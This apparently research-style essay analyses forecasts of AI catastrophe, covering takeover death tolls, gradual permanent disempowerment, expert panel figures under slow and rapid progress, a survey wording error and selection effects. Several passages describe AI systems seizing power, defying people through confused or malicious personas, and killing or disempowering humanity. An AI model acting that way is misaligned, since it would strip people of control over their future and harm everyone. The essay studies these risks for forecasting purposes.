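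These are good reasons to expect deaths to rise suddenly once defences fail. They don't explain why the killing would continue until nobody was left, since a defeated population may no longer be a threat. People are also spread across the world, unlike passengers on an airliner, who are all in the same crash.

Levin's most useful objection is that the AI might not be rational. When existing models defy people, they often seem to adopt a confused or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed the AI itself, so it wouldn't matter that sparing people would require little sacrifice.

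Levin calculates that about 89% of people would die given a takeover, compared with Greenblatt's 50%. Levin seems to count only the top two rows of the table as takeovers, which gives (29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89% if half of the people die on average in the middle row. But a takeover could also kill hardly anyone. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the bottom row, the figure would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. So Levin and Greenblatt may disagree partly about what counts as a takeover.

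Greenblatt's average doesn't rule out Levin's pattern either. An expected death toll of 50% could mean that half of humanity dies in every case, or that there is a 50% chance that everyone dies and a 50% chance that nobody does.

### Permanent losses without a sudden catastrophe

People could also permanently lose control of their future without anyone seizing power. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish permanent disempowerment from extinction and from the irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people survive but can never rebuild enough of what they lost. More than one of these can happen in the same future.

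People might gradually hand decisions over to AI because it did the work more reliably. Each step might be sensible, but people could end up with formal authority and no realistic way to change course. Delegation alone doesn't prove that they have lost control, because they may be able to take the decisions back. A forecaster who calls the loss of control permanent has to explain why they couldn't.

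Sienicki and Sienicki therefore split the total risk in two:

P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

They don't estimate any of these probabilities, but an example with invented numbers shows why the right-hand term matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 futures contain a catastrophe and 20 of those end in permanent loss, while people gradually and permanently lose control in another 60. The total risk is 8%, but a forecaster who considered only sudden catastrophes would report 2%. Greenblatt's 25% doesn't cover a gradual handover in which AIs acquire power through deals they largely keep.

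The chance of recovering from a catastrophe is a poor measure of safety by itself. Suppose a safeguard prevents 60 of the 80 recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the 20 unrecoverable ones. Of the 35 that remain, 15 are unrecoverable. The chance that a catastrophe is unrecoverable has risen from 20% to 43%, although the safeguard has made people safer.

### Who needs to know the difference

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, few decisions should depend on whether an AI takeover has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction, because people would lose control of the future in either case.

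Whether he is right depends on how bad disempowerment is compared with extinction. Here the loss from extinction is set at 100, and the other numbers are invented:

| Loss from disempowerment if people survive | Expected loss at a 10% chance of extinction | Expected loss at a 90% chance of extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.04 |
| 50 | 55 | 95 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 19 | 91 | 4.8 |

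The top row suits someone like Soares, who cares mainly about what becomes of the wider universe, and for that person Greenblatt's remark is correct. A commenter on Soares's post argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed. Soares suspects that they would change their minds on reflection, but governments have to answer to people with the views they hold now. The superforecasters who gave only a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe might not choose the top row either.

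Even a fivefold difference in expected loss may not change a decision. In every row, someone who thinks a takeover is likely has ample reason to try to prevent it. The difference matters more to someone who thinks a takeover is unlikely and is deciding whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile.

The separate parts of Greenblatt's estimate are more useful than the total for choosing between precautions. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases. These could save lives during a takeover or a failed attempt, and might make an attempt less likely to succeed. They would not protect people from industrial expansion by an AI that already held all the power. At that stage, survival would depend on whether the AI cared about people, so research into what AIs come to value would help more than shelters.

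The distinction also matters for warning the public. The same commenter said that if people are more likely to survive without power, telling them they will almost certainly die would mislead those who care most about staying alive. He compared it to a climate activist claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares denied misleading anyone, because he thinks every plausible future for humanity after such a takeover involves something he would call death.

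## How one forecast should change another

Someone who learns that AI is progressing faster than expected should usually raise their estimate of the chance of disaster. The size of the increase depends on how much more dangerous they think fast progress is than slow progress, and a single p(doom) figure doesn't show that difference. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to compare the two in the ninth wave of its survey, between May 19 and June 10, 2026.

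The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute described two ways AI might progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. The experts then estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within any five-year period. In the next wave they forecast some benefits of AI under the same scenarios, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes. These are the experts' medians:

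| Forecast | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

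Learning that progress will be rapid changes these forecasts by very different amounts. Forecast cybercrime losses rise by about half, while the forecast risk of catastrophe by 2100 rises fivefold. The risk by 2030 rises more than twelvefold but only reaches 1%, so on these medians even an expert who became certain of rapid progress would think such a catastrophe unlikely this decade.

News about AI progress should also leave forecasts of catastrophe from other causes almost unchanged. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI alone, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes. The median share of the total risk that experts attributed to AI was 67% in that scenario and about 30% in the slow one. If the 2% risk from AI in the slow scenario is 30% of the total, the total is about 7%, which again leaves roughly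 5%. Some experts would reject this subtraction because they think AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it.

### From 3.6% to 6%

To get an overall risk from the panel's figures, a forecaster weights each scenario by its probability. With only two scenarios, the calculation for 2100 is

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × 10% + P(slow) × 2%

Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets a risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If new evidence raises that chance to 50%, the risk becomes 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. Every ten percentage points added to the chance of rapid progress add 0.8 points to the risk.

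News about speed alone can't raise this person's estimate above 10%. To reach 30%, they would have to decide that rapid progress is more dangerous than they had thought, and a higher score on a programming test is poor evidence of that. Someone who thinks superintelligence will certainly arrive this century, and would be equally deadly whenever it came, should expect the disaster sooner but keep the same probability of it happening by 2100.

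The calculation is only an illustration, partly because medians do not combine exactly. Here are three invented forecasters whose median answers match the figures above:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Forecaster B | 20% | 1% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Median of the column | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3% |

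Combining the three medians gives 3.6%, but the median of the forecasters' own overall risks is 3%.

The calculation also leaves out a middle scenario, which may be the most likely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) uses slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the moderate one, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. On average, the economists surveyed gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

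If we apply the economists' weights to the panel's risks, the total depends mainly on the missing estimate of risk under moderate progress. The total is 3.1% if moderate progress is as safe as slow progress and 6.9% if it is as dangerous as rapid progress. That difference of 3.8 percentage points is larger than the 2.4-point increase from the news about progress in the two-scenario version.

### When 23% was not a probability

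The calculation needs a probability of rapid progress, but the best-known figure from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a predicted share of panellists. The survey asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, and the average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's November 2025 announcement of the panel's first results, originally reported this as the chance of a rapid scenario by 2030.

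A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* compared forecasting the share of a panel that will call progress rapid with forecasting a candidate's share of the vote. A candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 70% or 90% chance of winning the election. Similarly, someone certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguished three questions that the report had run together:

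- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to choose "rapid" as its most common answer?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The panel answered the question about shares. But the report's text presented the results as answers to the question about rapid progress itself, and a footnote described the question as the one about the panel's most common answer.

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. For the question about shares, titotal used slightly different assumptions and calculated a best answer of 35% under the institute's squared-error score. Under a score based on absolute error, the best answer would be 20%. The same belief can therefore lead to quite different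 survey answers, even if the forecaster makes no mistakes.

Forecasters probably made mistakes. The question came with three and a half pages of scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster said he had misread it. titotal therefore doubts that anyone can interpret the answers with confidence.

The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say "rapid". It defended the design because it could score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people might still disagree about whether progress had been rapid. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking about the panel's answers separates a stubborn forecaster's own views from what their peers will say. He also said the mistake did not greatly affect the report's five main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand, but recommended asking for the probability directly and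 adding other questions that the institute could score.

The mistake matters more when someone uses the number in another calculation. Treating 23% as the chance of rapid progress gives a 3.8% risk of catastrophe. But if everyone shares the assumptions about panel votes in the example above and would report the share they expect, someone who predicts a 23% share gives rapid progress only about a 4% chance. Their risk of catastrophe would be 2.3%.

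Karger and colleagues later asked for probabilities, and the averages for rapid progress were lower, at 14.0% among economists and 12.6% among superforecasters. These figures are still not direct forecasts of rapid progress, because respondents had to judge which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match.

### Whether speed is the cause

The gap between 2% and 10% might not be the effect of speed, because worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. The gap between two conditional forecasts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of AI itself, a point Karger and colleagues make about their employment forecasts.

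A race between countries could produce the panel's numbers even if the speed of progress had no effect on the risk. Suppose a race is 50% likely, and progress is rapid in 90% of futures with a race and 10% of futures without one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 11% with a race and 1% without, however fast AI progresses. If we learn that progress is rapid, the probability of a race rises to 90%, and the risk is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. If we learn that progress is slow, the probability of a race falls to 10%, and the risk is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%.

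In this example, an observer who sees rapid progress is right to raise their estimate to 10%. But a government that slowed AI without ending the race would not reduce the risk, which would still be 11%. An observer can use the panel's figures to decide how to respond to news, but a government needs to know how speed causes harm.

### Less time to prepare

In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panellists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it gives policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity, since some expected earlier, smaller accidents to lead to protective rules.

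In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this chance by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 42% for a superintelligence created in 2030 and 22% for one created in 2050. On these figures, someone whose expected date moved from 2050 to 2030 should raise their estimate of the risk from a superintelligence, once created, by 20 percentage points.

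The one-point rate is very uncertain. It is equivalent to assuming that researchers would solve alignment in about fifty years at a steady pace, but easy discoveries may come first, and the number of researchers may grow. McAleese also expects research to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers will know better what kind of system they must align. An earlier arrival would then be somewhat less harmful than the number of lost years suggests, because the lost years would be those furthest from superintelligence, when research is least useful.

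### More time exposed to other dangers

An aligned superintelligence might remove most other risks, so the later it arrives, the longer people are exposed to them. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as people remain vulnerable to it. A step risk comes with a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence.

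A year's delay adds very little state risk. McAleese takes his figures from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Existential risk from natural causes is about 1 in 10,000 per century. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage add about 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics add 1 in 10,000. The total is about 0.003% a year, roughly 1/300 of the one percentage point that a year of alignment research is supposed to remove.

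Risks from other new technologies change the comparison. Ord's estimates for this century are 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers created by people and 1 in 50 for other dangers created by people. McAleese combines them into a risk of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. If aligned superintelligence came first, it might help people avoid these dangers.

A ten-year delay could let engineered pathogens become widely available before superintelligence arrives. If alignment research removes one percentage point of risk a year, the delay removes 10 points and adds at most the 3.3 points that Ord gives to engineered pandemics, so total risk falls. If research removes only 0.2 points a year, the delay removes 2 points and could increase total risk. The added risk would be less than 3.3 points because superintelligence helps with pandemics only if it is aligned, and McAleese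 gave that only even odds in 2022.

Delay can have indirect effects too. As computers get cheaper, more groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including some without safety teams. A war in the meantime could make countries more reckless and cooperation harder. McAleese would rather slow all dangerous technologies together while speeding up protective ones, though he admits this would be hard to coordinate.

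The panel's medians also imply 1.15 million more deaths from three diseases in 2050 if AI progresses slowly than if it progresses rapidly. But the rapid scenario adds 8 percentage points of catastrophe risk, which amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths by 2100, assuming a world population of 8 billion and the minimum toll of 10% of people. The disease gap would have to last about 56 years to match that. The comparison is crude because a catastrophe could kill far more than 10% of people, and AI could also reduce deaths from many other diseases. Many panellists also doubted that AI-discovered treatments would soon make much difference, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths from the three diseases high.

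### When danger delays progress

Forecasts of risk should also change forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. Halstead of the AI Futures Project suggests that alignment problems could delay an automated coder. Alignment tests have already delayed a release, when OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Governments could also cause delays. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 safety concerns would lead the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union to restrict an AI system's first release to the public. Among experts, the median chance was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released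 both models.

Forecasters drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's earlier decision to voluntarily withhold a Mythos model. Those who expected early restrictions took it as a sign that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act. Those who expected later restrictions argued that voluntary restraint by companies replaces state action.

An accident could also lead to restrictions. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts thought that such an event, if it happened, had a 50% chance of happening by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance overall by then.

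Bad news about alignment can therefore raise the estimated chance that AGI would cause a catastrophe and lower the estimated chance that it arrives soon. Suppose someone gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 6%. Tests then show that models are much harder to align than expected, and the chance of catastrophe given AGI doubles to 20%. If nothing else changed, the risk would be 12%. If the same tests lead companies and governments to slow down, so that AGI has only a 40% chance of arriving within the ten years, the risk is 8%.

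This offset could be weaker than it looks. A restriction on public release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally to build the next one. Some of the 4 points may also be postponed beyond the ten years instead of avoided, unless people use the extra time to make AGI safer.

### What AI safety leaders believe

If faster progress raises the risk, we might expect people with earlier dates for AGI to give higher probabilities of disaster. A survey from February 2026 seems to show this. Its 59 respondents were leaders in AI safety and related fields who attended a summit on existential risk and agreed to share their answers. Here are their medians beside those of the expert panel:

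| | Safety leaders | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|
| AGI threshold | Can do more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people | Beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at up to five times the cost |
| Median date | 2033 | 2050, if it arrives this century |
| Bad outcome by 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people |
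| Median risk | 25% | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The leaders' AGI threshold includes manual work, but the panel's does not. One respondent would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, so the gap between the groups is probably wider than 17 years. Their risk estimates are even harder to compare, because humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone being killed.

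Among the leaders, those who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. Dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, which ranged from 5% to 95%.

We can't conclude from the gap between the groups that expecting AGI soon makes people more worried. People who are already worried are more likely to work on AI safety, and so are people who expect AGI soon. This selection can create a pattern even if the two beliefs are unrelated.

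Imagine 400 people, half of whom expect AGI soon and half of whom think AI is very dangerous, with 100 people holding each combination of views. The numbers who go into AI safety depend on both beliefs:

| Belief | Number of people | Go into AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon, very dangerous | 100 | 50 |
| AGI soon, not very dangerous | 100 | 10 |
| AGI later, very dangerous | 100 | 10 |
| AGI later, not very dangerous | 100 | 1 |

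Of the 400 people, 71 go into AI safety. Among those 71, 85% expect AGI soon and 85% think AI is very dangerous. Among the other 329, both figures are 43%. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the beliefs are strongly linked, although there is no link between them across all 400 people.

Selection can also hide a real link. Among the 71 in the example, the few who expect AGI later are slightly more likely to think it very dangerous, because hardly anyone joins without either expecting AGI soon or thinking it very dangerous. The correlation in the wider population could therefore be stronger than the weak one among the real leaders. Shared sources also make the correlation harder to interpret. One attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their views and given them influential memos to read before the survey, though an organiser replied that many had probably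 answered before reading the memos.

Profession seems to matter less than this kind of selection. *Introducing LEAP* reports that forecasts were similar across the panel's groups of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 7.8% of comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

Following the same people over time would be more informative than comparing groups. The Forecasting Research Institute can do this because 264 of its experts and superforecasters answered both the first and eighth survey waves, about nine months apart. In that time, the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.2 points on a ten-level scale, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39. The institute could check whether those who moved their AGI dates earlier also raised their risk estimates.

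Researchers can also ask people in advance how they would react to news. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the institute, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to forecast AI acceleration and its effects on society, assuming several hypothetical results of AI evaluations. If one of those results occurs, researchers can compare the participants' new forecasts with what they said they would believe.

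### Three ways to merge forecasts badly

Treating AGI dates, misaligned goals and extinction as one subject makes it easy to mistake a forecast of one event for a forecast of another. The safety leaders' 25% covers extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and one of the leaders put extinction alone below 10%. If the whole 25% consisted of AI takeovers, and Greenblatt is right that about a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone, the chance of extinction would be about 6%, and reporting it as 25% would overstate it fourfold.

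Respondents didn't agree on what disempowerment meant. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Forecasting a different event can also change the date. AI researchers put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI. Changing the period also changes the forecast, as when journalists turned Hubinger's ten-year forecast into one for 2030.

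Dropping a forecast's condition is a less visible mistake. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event where Soares presented the case for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They used a question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median was in the 40–60% range before the event and 60–80% afterwards. The researchers' median in 2023 was 5%, but their question did not include that assumption.

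Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the added condition may have raised the answers. They also mention the self-selected audience, the use of ranges instead of exact percentages and AI progress since 2023. The published comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. But suppose an audience member puts the risk at 50% if companies proceed unimpeded and 10% if governments intervene, and thinks intervention is 60% likely. Their overall risk is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%, about half the 50% they gave in the survey.

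Forecast dates should also change with the chance of a slowdown. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of an automated coder by the end of November 2027, assuming that nobody slows AI down. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the figure falls to 40%. Multiplying the 50% by a risk estimate that assumes governments will step in would also be a mistake, because the two numbers apply to different futures.

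Finally, a forecaster can count the same worry twice. The person whose risk estimate rose from 3.6% to 6% when rapid progress became more likely might then double it to 12% because rapid progress leaves less time for alignment research. But the 6% already includes the lack of time, which is part of why the panel put the risk at 10% under rapid progress and only 2% under slow progress. The 12% also contradicts this person's own assumptions, under which the risk would be only 10% even if rapid progress were certain.

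People who add up the risks from different dangers can count the same risk twice. If AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and engineered pandemics have a 5% chance, the total is 15% only if the two never overlap. If 3 percentage points of each figure come from pandemics that people start with AI's help, the correct total is 12%. Ignoring a link can also make an estimate too low, as in the two-worlds example, where treating misalignment and takeover as independent gave 20% instead of 32.5%.
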